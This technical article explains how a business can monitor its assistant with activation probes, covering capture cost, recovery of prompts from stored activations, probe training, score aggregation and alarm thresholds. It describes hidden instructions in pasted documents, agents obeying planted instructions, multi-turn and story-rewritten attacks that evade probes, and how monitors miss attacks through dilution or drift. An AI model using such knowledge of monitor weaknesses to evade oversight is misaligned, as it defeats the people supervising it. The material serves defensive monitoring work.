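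The shop could start with vLLM's own extraction for collecting training data and replaying failures, since a slowdown hardly matters offline. OrigaMI has the most suitable design for live monitoring but isn't ready for production. The new vLLM Hook, set to read only the last prompt token at one layer, is probably more practical. The shop should measure the slowdown on its own traffic before relying on vLLM Hook.

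### How much data one request produces

Schmitt-Ulms uses a long request to Qwen3-8B to show how large captured activations can be. With 8,192 tokens, four layers, 4,096 numbers per activation and 2 bytes per number, the total is

$$8{,}192 \times 4 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 268{,}435{,}456\ \text{bytes} \approx 268\ \text{MB}$$

An engine represents each token as a 4-byte ID, so the whole prompt takes up about 33 kB, roughly 8,000 times less than the activations. At 10,000 such requests a day, the shop would produce 2.7 TB of activations daily, or about 80 TB a month.

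Capturing every layer of a larger model produces even more data per token. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a 1,500-token sequence in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. One activation per token at each layer comes to 1.97 GB, and adding the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts brings the total to about 5.9 GB.

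A monitor needs to keep almost none of this. A simple probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *s* is the score. The calculation turns 4,096 numbers into one. If the GPU does it as soon as the layer finishes, only the score has to leave the GPU, and the engine can overwrite the activation as usual. Scoring all 8,192 tokens at one layer produces about 33 kB of scores, and keeping only the highest score takes 4 bytes. OrigaMI works this way. Blum and colleagues put the typical output at a few bytes per request, which the engine copies when it already has to coordinate with the CPU.

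Scoring on the GPU also lets the engine act on the result immediately. One of OrigaMI's examples checks the activation at layer 12 for signs of a harmful request. If it finds them, it adds a direction associated with refusal at layers 15 to 23, while the model is still processing the same token. If the engine had to copy the activation to main memory first, the model would have to wait for the result or continue without it.

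Investigations need full activations, but the shop can usually recompute them by replaying the saved conversation. Text takes up less space than activations and remains useful if the model changes, whereas the shop can't train a probe for the new model on the old model's activations. Replayed activations may differ slightly from the originals because a different mix of requests in a batch can change the rounding. If an incident might depend on these differences, the shop should save the original activations for that conversation.

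### Recovering a prompt from stored activations

Stored activations can reveal a customer's exact words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost always give different activations at the last token in standard transformers. The exceptions require weights that have essentially no chance of arising from ordinary random initialisation and training. The team also compared activations from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

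An algorithm called SIPIT recovers a prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. It requires the model's weights and works from left to right. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the stored activation. It then keeps that token and repeats the process for each later position. To avoid trying the whole vocabulary, it calculates how the input would have to change to bring the model's activation closer to the stored one, and tries the most promising tokens first. With Llama 3.1 8B, it needed about 270 candidates per token on average, out of a vocabulary of roughly 128,000.

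SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the small model GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, taking about nine minutes for each. At that rate, a 200-token prompt would take around three hours on one GPU. A long document would take much more computing, but the maximum number of candidate tokens grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt, so length gives limited protection. Adding a little noise to the stored activations doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the algorithm still works if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens.

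In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran SIPIT on GPT-2 with 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered all of them. Their own, slower method recovered 97.5% of such prompts exactly. Most of its errors were in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly, so even a failed attempt could expose a name or a medical condition. An attacker could also tell which attempts had failed without seeing the original text, because the tokens recovered in those attempts did not reproduce the stored activations.

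Keeping only the last token's activation makes the prompt harder to recover. In principle, that activation still identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the text from it efficiently. However, someone who suspects that a customer sent a particular message can easily test this by running the model on that message and checking whether the activations match.

An attacker's need for the model's weights does little to protect a company that uses an open-weight model, because those weights are public. Fine-tuning the model privately may not provide enough protection either. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of the systems that run language models, describes an attack on internal activations that exploits the similarity between a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

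The KV cache needs protection too, even if the company never captures activations. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes how to reconstruct prompts from it, again using the model's weights, and notes that large cloud services often move the cache out of GPU memory. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), one layer's cache is enough to reconstruct a prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* also covers a defence called KV-Cloak, which reversibly scrambles the cache. Its developers report that attackers then recover only noise and that KV-Cloak has little effect on the model's accuracy or speed.

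The files saved by vLLM's own extraction contain the token numbers alongside the activations, so anyone with a file and the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can read the prompt without an attack. The files go to the server's temporary folder by default, so the shop should choose a restricted folder instead. It should also leave off the option that lets API users choose where to save the files, which, according to vLLM's warning, would let them write anywhere on the server.

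Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts they came from. They point out that when Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's parameters are not personal data, the analysis concerned training data and did not consider activations from live conversations. Until regulators settle the question, a company would be wise to assume that the duties apply.

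The shop should therefore delete activations no later than the conversations they came from. It should label every file with a request number so that when a customer asks it to delete their data, staff can find the activations as well as the text. The same applies to backups and to copies in a probe's training set. Only people with permission to read the conversations should have access to the activations, and the shop should encrypt the files and log who opens them. If it sends activations to an outside company for analysis, the contract should treat this as sending the messages.

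Full capture should be off by default. An engineer can switch it on for a specific investigation and set a date for deleting the results. The shop can keep probe scores for longer, since a single score reveals far less than an activation. But a score that marks a named customer as a likely fraudster is still sensitive and needs its own access rules and deletion date.

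## Building a probe that detects one kind of behaviour

Once the activations and labels are ready, an engineer can fit a probe for something like refund manipulation in minutes. Most of the work lies in choosing the examples and finding out whether the probe copes with messages unlike them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough that two people would usually label the same message the same way.
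2. Collect positives (messages that show the behaviour), ordinary negatives (typical harmless traffic) and hard negatives (harmless messages that resemble the positives), each from several sources.
3. Set aside at least one whole source for the final test.
4. Run the messages through the deployed model, with its usual hidden instructions, and save the activations at several layers.
5. Fit a probe at each layer and keep the layer that does best on examples left out of the fitting.
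6. Choose how to combine the scores of individual tokens into one score for the message.
7. Test the finished probe on the source from step 3, and count the errors separately for each kind of message.

### Choosing the examples

The behaviour has to be something the model could recognise from the text. For example, a probe could be trained to detect messages that tell the assistant to ignore the refund policy or claim the authority to change it. No probe can detect whether a blender really arrived cracked, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to determine that.

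Training on hard negatives, which resemble the target behaviour but aren't examples of it, helps the probe distinguish the two. For the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues used harmless security questions that experts had collected and labelled, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. The shop's hard negatives would include messages from a customer who quotes the policy and disputes it, and from one who politely asks for an exception.

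Real positives are often scarce, so a company may have to invent some. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, using only messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the team had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that involved the same field and the same kinds of people. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the tone, language and style the same within each pair.

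The team also dropped messages that GPT-4o rated as borderline. To remove messages whose wording still gave away the label, they trained a classifier based only on which words a message contained, and discarded the messages it classified most easily. This left about 8,000 messages. Even so, the finished probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. The classification changed when the team deleted the word "emergency".

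The shop could use the same method to write two equally long, equally angry messages about the same blender, one manipulative and one honest. A classifier that uses only the words in a message is also a useful baseline. If this classifier does as well as the probe on new messages, the shop doesn't need activations for this job.

### Fitting the probe

The simplest probe computes the weighted sum *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, introduced earlier for scoring on the GPU, and converts it into a probability:

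$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make these probabilities fit the labels. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give the usual measure of fit, the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

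Here *N* is the number of examples, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Only one of the two terms applies to any example. If a message is manipulative, a probability of 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. The slope of the loss shows how training corrects them:

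$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)\,h_i$$

Each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to this slope. When the probe misses a manipulative message, *p* − *y* is close to −1, so the step shifts *w* towards that message's activation. Messages that the probe already classifies correctly have almost no effect.

A probe's perfect score on its training examples is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. An activation from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can almost always separate 1,000 examples without error, even if the labels are random. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, used one. Only a test on examples left out of the fitting can show whether the probe has learned anything general.

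A linear probe adds up evidence from each number in an activation separately, so it can miss a pattern that depends on two numbers being high together. Oldfield and colleagues add terms that multiply these numbers together, and report accuracy gains of up to 10% over linear probes for some models and categories of harmful prompt. But extra flexibility can make a probe worse on unfamiliar data, so it is sensible to try a linear probe first. On datasets absent from training, Fomin's linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.912, while a small neural network reached 0.841.

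Developers usually have to test several layers to find the best one. McKenzie and colleagues compared the layers of Llama 3.3 70B by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. They used layer 31, which had performed best in an earlier trial. Kramár and colleagues simply used the layer halfway through the model.

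Fomin found little average difference between two late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 82.3% accuracy at one and 81.8% at the other. Token position mattered more, and the better position depended on the attack. Reading the last token of the user's message caught 71% of one set of malicious emails, compared with 29% at the end of the prompt, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For a set of plainly harmful requests, reading the end of the prompt worked better, catching 65% compared with 43%.

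### Combining the scores of many tokens

The labels describe whole messages, but the model computes an activation for every token. A probe can use the last token's activation alone, as Fomin's does, or it can score every token and combine the scores. Below, *v*<sub>t</sub> is the score of token *t* and *n* is the number of tokens.

The simplest combination is the mean:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t$$

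Suppose a customer pastes in a document of 1,000 tokens, in which 20 consecutive tokens form a hidden instruction. Those 20 score 10 each, and the other 980 score −1. The mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 10 + 980 \times (-1)}{1{,}000} = -0.78$$

With an alarm threshold of 0, the probe would classify the document as harmless, even though it scored every token of the instruction correctly. This effect, called dilution, gets worse as the harmless text gets longer.

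A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. Kramár and colleagues credit this design to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The probe updates a running value *m* at each token and reports the highest value it reaches:

$$m_t = \alpha v_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad s_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t m_t$$

With α = 0.5, the current token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. In the example, *m* climbs from −1 to almost 10 by the end of the hidden instruction, however much harmless text surrounds it.

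An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It has a second list of weights, *q*, that gives each token an importance *a*<sub>t</sub> = *q* · *h*<sub>t</sub>, and it takes a weighted average:

$$s_{\text{att}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{a_t} v_t}{\sum_t e^{a_t}}$$

Suppose the 20 harmful tokens have an importance of 2 and the others 0. Each harmful token counts about 7.4 times as much as a harmless one, and the score rises to 0.44, enough to raise an alarm. But in a document of 100,000 tokens, the harmless tokens outweigh them again and the score is −0.98. The probe needs little compute to run while a model writes, because it only updates the two sums with each new token.

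Taking a maximum avoids dilution altogether. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own scoring weights. It finds the highest-scoring token for each head *k* and adds up the results:

$$s_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k} \max_t v_{k,t}$$

If a probe uses the maximum token score, a single harmless token can cause a false alarm, so longer texts are more likely to cause one. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, a 200-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

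The maximum of rolling means, a design from McKenzie and colleagues, is a compromise. It averages the scores within a short window, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest average:

$$s_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=t-W+1}^{t} v_j$$

With a window of *W* = 10, at least one window falls entirely inside the hidden instruction, so the score is 10. A single stray token scoring 10 among tokens scoring −1 gives only 0.1. Kramár and colleagues replaced the plain average in each window with an attention-weighted one.

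The table gives each method's score for the hidden instruction in a short and a long document, and for one stray token in otherwise harmless text. MultiMax has one head here, and the rolling mean is the plain version.

| Method | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 100,000 | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.78 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
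| Attention | 0.44 | −0.98 | −0.92 |
| MultiMax | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Maximum rolling mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Most tokens in a harmful conversation are themselves harmless, so a probe that learns to label all of them harmful will also flag harmless openings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a loss that concentrates on the tokens most relevant to the label. A probe trained with this loss can keep giving an opening a low harm score until later text changes its meaning.

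### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts, 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and an unreported number of hard negatives. The ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product. The ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another, and only the test set included coding requests.

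The main training set contained no long prompts. The team made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team placed each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Many of these harmful requests had also appeared in the short training data, so the team excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks from the test.

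To choose an alarm threshold for each probe, they minimised a weighted average of its error rates on the validation data:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is the error rate on one kind of prompt. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare real attacks are, and a company with different priorities would choose other weights.

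The team trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the version of each with the lowest validation error. This lowered test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed, while the best design beat the mean linear probe by 3.9 points. A company with limited time should try several designs before it tries many seeds.

The first four rows of results below show false alarms, and the last five show missed attacks. The team selected the "rolling attention" design for further experiments.

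| Kind of prompt | Mean linear | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | Attention, trained on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short: flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary, long: flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 7.76% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| Hard negatives, short: flagged | 11.41% | 16.78% | 10.07% | 4.70% | 6.71% | 7.04% |
| Hard negatives, several turns: flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 4.92% |
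| Attacks, short: missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 15.31% | 8.58% | 9.40% |
| Attacks, long: missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 0.4% | 3.03% | 1.34% |
| Attacks, several turns: missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 30.50% | 26.25% | 29.34% |
| Known jailbreaks: missed | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.40% | 5.17% | 2.41% | 3.33% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories: missed | 47.56% | 14.15% | 43.39% | 44.78% | 42.46% | 35.50% |

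Long prompts caused the failures expected from the arithmetic. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, and the plain attention probe missed 87.88%. MultiMax and the moving average caught nearly all of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% and 13.55% of ordinary long prompts, respectively. Rolling attention missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the ordinary long prompts.

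The mean linear probe may have had an unfair disadvantage. In a side experiment on other tasks, Kramár and colleagues found that their linear probes did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, probably because they had tuned the training settings for larger probes. This could explain some of the linear probe's errors on short prompts, but it probably doesn't explain why the miss rate rises from 13.69% to 99.13% when the prompts get longer.

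Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the same problem, but training cost 22 times as much. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 2 bytes per number, a 900,000-token prompt produces about 7.4 GB of activations at a single layer. A training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. Rolling attention came close to the same accuracy after training only on short prompts.

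Attacks spread over several turns and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories remained difficult for every method. Every method that flagged fewer than 5% of ordinary long prompts, including Gemini models that judged the text, missed at least 13% of the multi-turn attacks and at least 20% of the rewritten ones. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. The probe's ten-token window is also poorly suited to detecting an intention that emerges over several messages.

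The study ranks its methods by overall test error and reports 2.64% for rolling attention. Applying the published weights to the published rates gives about 4.2% instead, so the separate rates are a safer guide. The differences between the best few designs were not statistically significant, and the main results cover only cyber-attack prompts.

The shop's typical prompt is only 200 tokens, so dilution is a minor concern and a mean or attention probe may be enough. In the side experiment, which used the open model Gemma 2 9B and no long prompts, the plain attention probe was among the best designs and beat logistic regression by about 0.03 AUROC. Rolling attention becomes worthwhile when customers can attach long documents or email threads.

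### Starting from invented examples

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well a probe trained on synthetic data works on other data by applying their high-stakes probe to six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health posts and conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too. People agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time, so the labels were reasonable, although the concept of "high stakes" was vague.

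The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. McKenzie and colleagues report in their summary of the work that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised this from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. They trained the probe first on the invented messages and then on the new examples, half of which were high-stakes. This worked better than training on the new examples alone.

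The improvement comes from the four datasets that had examples to spare, and the added examples came from the same datasets as the test messages. It shows how quickly a probe adapts to a setting that the company can sample, but is little evidence of how the probe would perform in an unfamiliar one. For the shop, spending an afternoon labelling 32 real conversations would probably help more than adding thousands of invented messages. If manipulation is rare, finding 16 real cases may take longer than labelling them.

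Rolling means did worse than mean, softmax and attention probes in this study, the reverse of the Gemini result. (A softmax probe weights each token by its own score.) McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, whereas a maximum responds to the few most alarming words. A rolling window therefore suits evidence concentrated in one place, such as an instruction hidden in a document, while a method that uses every message suits evidence spread across a conversation, such as a customer gradually wearing down the assistant.

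The project used about $7,000 of computing, which is cheap by commercial standards. That total includes failed experiments and the text classifiers used for comparison. The team needed two H100 GPUs to collect activations from the 70-billion-parameter model, then up to two hours on one older A100 to train the probes. Storing the 414 GB of datasets and activations cost less than $10 a month.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

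The same study's best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones. This recall is compatible with an AUROC above 0.91 because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while recall is measured at one.

Every threshold gives a probe a false positive rate *f* and a recall *R*, the share of harmful cases it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, and AUROC is the area under this curve:

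$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 R(f)\,df$$

AUROC averages a probe's recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, giving each equal weight. But a company that can't tolerate a false positive rate above 1% will only use the first hundredth of that range, so good recall at a rate of 30% raises AUROC without making the probe more useful to that company.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful messages form two bell curves of equal width, with averages 1.95 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.916, about the same as for McKenzie and colleagues' probe. To flag only 1% of harmless messages, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is 0.38 standard deviations above the harmful average, so the probe catches only about 35% of harmful messages.

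The shop should therefore ask for recall at the false positive rate it can tolerate, and use AUROC to compare designs early on. Measuring a 1% false positive rate takes many harmless examples, because with 200 the threshold depends on the two highest scores, while with 5,000 it depends on the top 50.

### Holding out whole datasets

A random split of the data can make a probe look much better than it is. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where each test part contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts.

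Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. There were 17 rounds because Fomin merged one set of 114 prompts into a much larger related dataset. AUROC over all the held-out prompts fell to 0.912. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B and more than 15 points for two small Qwen models.

Accuracy fell by very different amounts across datasets. The first column of figures below gives the probe's accuracy on held-back prompts from a dataset it had trained on, and the second gives its accuracy when it had trained on none of that dataset. The columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

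| Dataset | Familiar dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav, mixed prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire, mixed prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron, ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset, mixed prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard, mixed prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so 82.6% accuracy means that a probe trained without them flagged about one in six. A company that relied on the first column would expect the probe to flag fewer than one in a hundred.

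Part of the explanation may be that a probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those 11, identifying the dataset is enough to know the label. A probe that learned "business emails are harmless" would do very well in cross-validation. To test how easily the datasets can be told apart, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time.

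Single-label datasets do not fully explain the gap, which was also 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets with a real mixture of labels. Fomin did not prove that these shortcuts cause the gap either. Deleting 14 suspicious features from a version of the probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Some of the fall in overall AUROC may also come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which need not share a scale, but pooling cannot explain the large drops on individual datasets.

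Companies can currently measure this gap more easily than they can close it. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the directions that identify a dataset, failed to close it. The best improved the overall result by 0.7 points.

The shop can test how well its probe works on a new source of messages by leaving each source out of training in turn. A linear probe takes minutes to fit, so training one for each source is quick. The sources might be web chats, emails, messages that staff wrote while pretending to be fraudsters, and examples from a language model. Every source should contain both manipulative and honest messages. The shop should record recall and the false positive rate separately for each left-out source, because an average could hide that the probe works on web chats but fails on emails.

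All near-copies of a message belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. If a language model wrote ten versions of one fraudulent request, training on seven and testing on the other three mostly measures memorisation. Messages from the most recent month make a good final test, because the live probe will always run on traffic newer than its training data.

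## Setting alarm thresholds and paying for continuous monitoring

A probe gives every exchange a score, and the company has to choose the score at which it acts. Suppose that 100 of every million exchanges with the shop's assistant are manipulative, and that the shop's probe performs like McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe, which caught 43% of its targets while flagging 1% of other messages. The shop's probe would catch 43 of the 100 manipulative exchanges but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 0.4% of its 10,042 alarms would be correct.

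The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If *π* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *R* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms in this example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0043% with no loss of recall, which few probes come close to achieving.

The workload may still be bearable for a small business. With 10,000 exchanges a day, the shop would get about 100 alarms a day, of which about one every two days would be real. Checking them at three minutes each would take five hours a day. If one exchange in 100 were manipulative instead of one in 10,000, the same probe would produce 4,300 true alarms and 9,900 false ones per million exchanges, and precision would rise to 30%. Refund manipulation may well be that common, but requests for help with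 a biological weapon are surely much rarer.

A second detector can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the shop sends every flagged exchange to a text monitor that catches 90% of manipulative exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the text monitor confirms about 39 of the 43 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises from 0.4% to 28%, and overall recall falls from 43% to 39%.

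The two detectors' false alarms may not be independent, because an angry customer who quotes the refund policy could set off both. If the text monitor flagged 20% of the harmless exchanges that the probe had flagged, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 1.9%. The shop can measure this percentage by running the text monitor on a few hundred of the probe's false alarms.

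### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

To limit false alarms, the shop can score *m* harmless conversations that played no part in training and set the threshold at the highest score. None of those conversations would trigger an alarm, but the next harmless one might score higher. A threshold that flags a share *q* of harmless traffic has a probability of (1 − *q*)<sup>m</sup> of flagging none of the *m* examples. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the false positive rate, with 95% confidence:

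$$q_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

With 69 examples, the bound is 4.25%. Lower limits need many more examples, roughly three divided by the false positive rate:

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers, and a threshold at the highest harmless score may miss most of the harmful cases. With more examples, the shop can use a lower threshold and keep the same guarantee. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the general rule. If the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *m* harmless scores, the bound *u* is the solution of

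$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{k}u^k(1-u)^{m-k} = 0.05$$

With 100 examples, setting the threshold at the second-highest score gives a bound of 4.66%. The shop could set it as low as the twelfth-highest score if it had 372 examples, and the bound would still be below 5%.

The guarantee holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the live service. Ten versions of one conversation count as roughly one example. The examples also have to match the unit on which the shop acts. If the probe scores every message separately and each harmless message has a false positive rate *p*, a harmless conversation of *n* messages triggers at least one alarm with probability

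$$1-(1-p)^n$$

if the errors are independent. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per message becomes 40.1% over ten messages and 64.2% over twenty. Scores within a conversation usually rise and fall together, which makes the increase smaller, but nobody can calculate the true rate from the message rate alone. The shop should therefore take the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold from those.

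### Thresholds that fail on new data

Gao tested whether thresholds chosen this way stay within a false positive budget of 5% or 10% on new data. The study covers four tasks:

- High-stakes messages: recognising the messages that McKenzie and colleagues' probe was built to detect.
- Refusals: predicting whether the small model Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before it starts to reply.
- AgentDojo: predicting whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction that someone has planted in data the agent reads through its tools. Gao ran each case ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case.
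- ST-WebAgentBench: predicting whether an agent that works in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, will fail its task.

The results for the activation probes are below. Each pair of percentages gives the false positive rate on the test data, followed by recall.

| Task | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
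| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

On the first two tasks, the probes stayed within budget but missed many cases. Adding text features to the probes raised recall on high-stakes messages to 64.2% at the 5% budget. No monitor reached 80% recall at both budgets, which Gao had set in advance as the minimum.

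On AgentDojo, the activation probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%) at the threshold chosen for a 10% false-alarm budget. The two monitors that used text features flagged 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation probe would have flagged 14 or more only 0.17% of the time. They probably came from different distributions, since the agent's tasks in the two sets did not overlap. Another probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

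For ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. The procedure therefore abstained, setting no threshold and raising no alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false positives, so anyone reading its results should first check that it had a threshold.

The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on the choice of unit. When Gao counted a single attempt per case, the combined monitor's recall at the 10% budget ranged from 0 to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. There were also only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. The study is good evidence that a threshold can fail on unfamiliar tasks, but not of how often this happens.

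False positive rates also missed their target in another comparison. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of safe replies in their calibration data, then tested four probes on replies written by Qwen 2.5 32B. The probes flagged between 2.5% and 6.8% of the safe replies, while two text monitors flagged 0.2% and 2.1%. The probe with the best recall at this setting, 92.8%, also had the highest false positive rate. It would raise 68,000 false alarms per million safe replies instead of the intended 10,000.

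A company can detect this problem without labelling anything. When harmful exchanges are very rare, almost every alarm is false, so the overall alarm rate is close to the false positive rate. If the shop expects 100 alarms from 10,000 exchanges and gets 250 several days in a row, either the threshold has probably stopped working or an attack has begun. Reading 20 of the alarms should show which.

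### Sending only some cases to a second detector

In a cascade, the second detector sees only the cases that the probe sends it. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, *τ*<sub>1</sub> and *τ*<sub>2</sub>, to decide what happens to a prompt with probe score *s*:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

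The language model is most useful for scores between the two thresholds, where the probe is least certain. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost. On the Gemini cyber-attack data, the cascade had a lower error rate than either detector alone while using the language model for 8% of prompts, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Flash alone at about 1/50 of its cost. The two figures probably come from different thresholds, because sending 8% of prompts of average length to the language model would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all.

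Under this rule, a high score alone can flag a prompt, so the language model can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes. A cascade can instead send every suspicious case to the second detector. This makes many more false alarms from the first detector tolerable, because each one uses some computing but doesn't lead directly to a refusal. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, raising the probe's false positive rate from 1% to 10% would increase its recall from about 35% to 75%.

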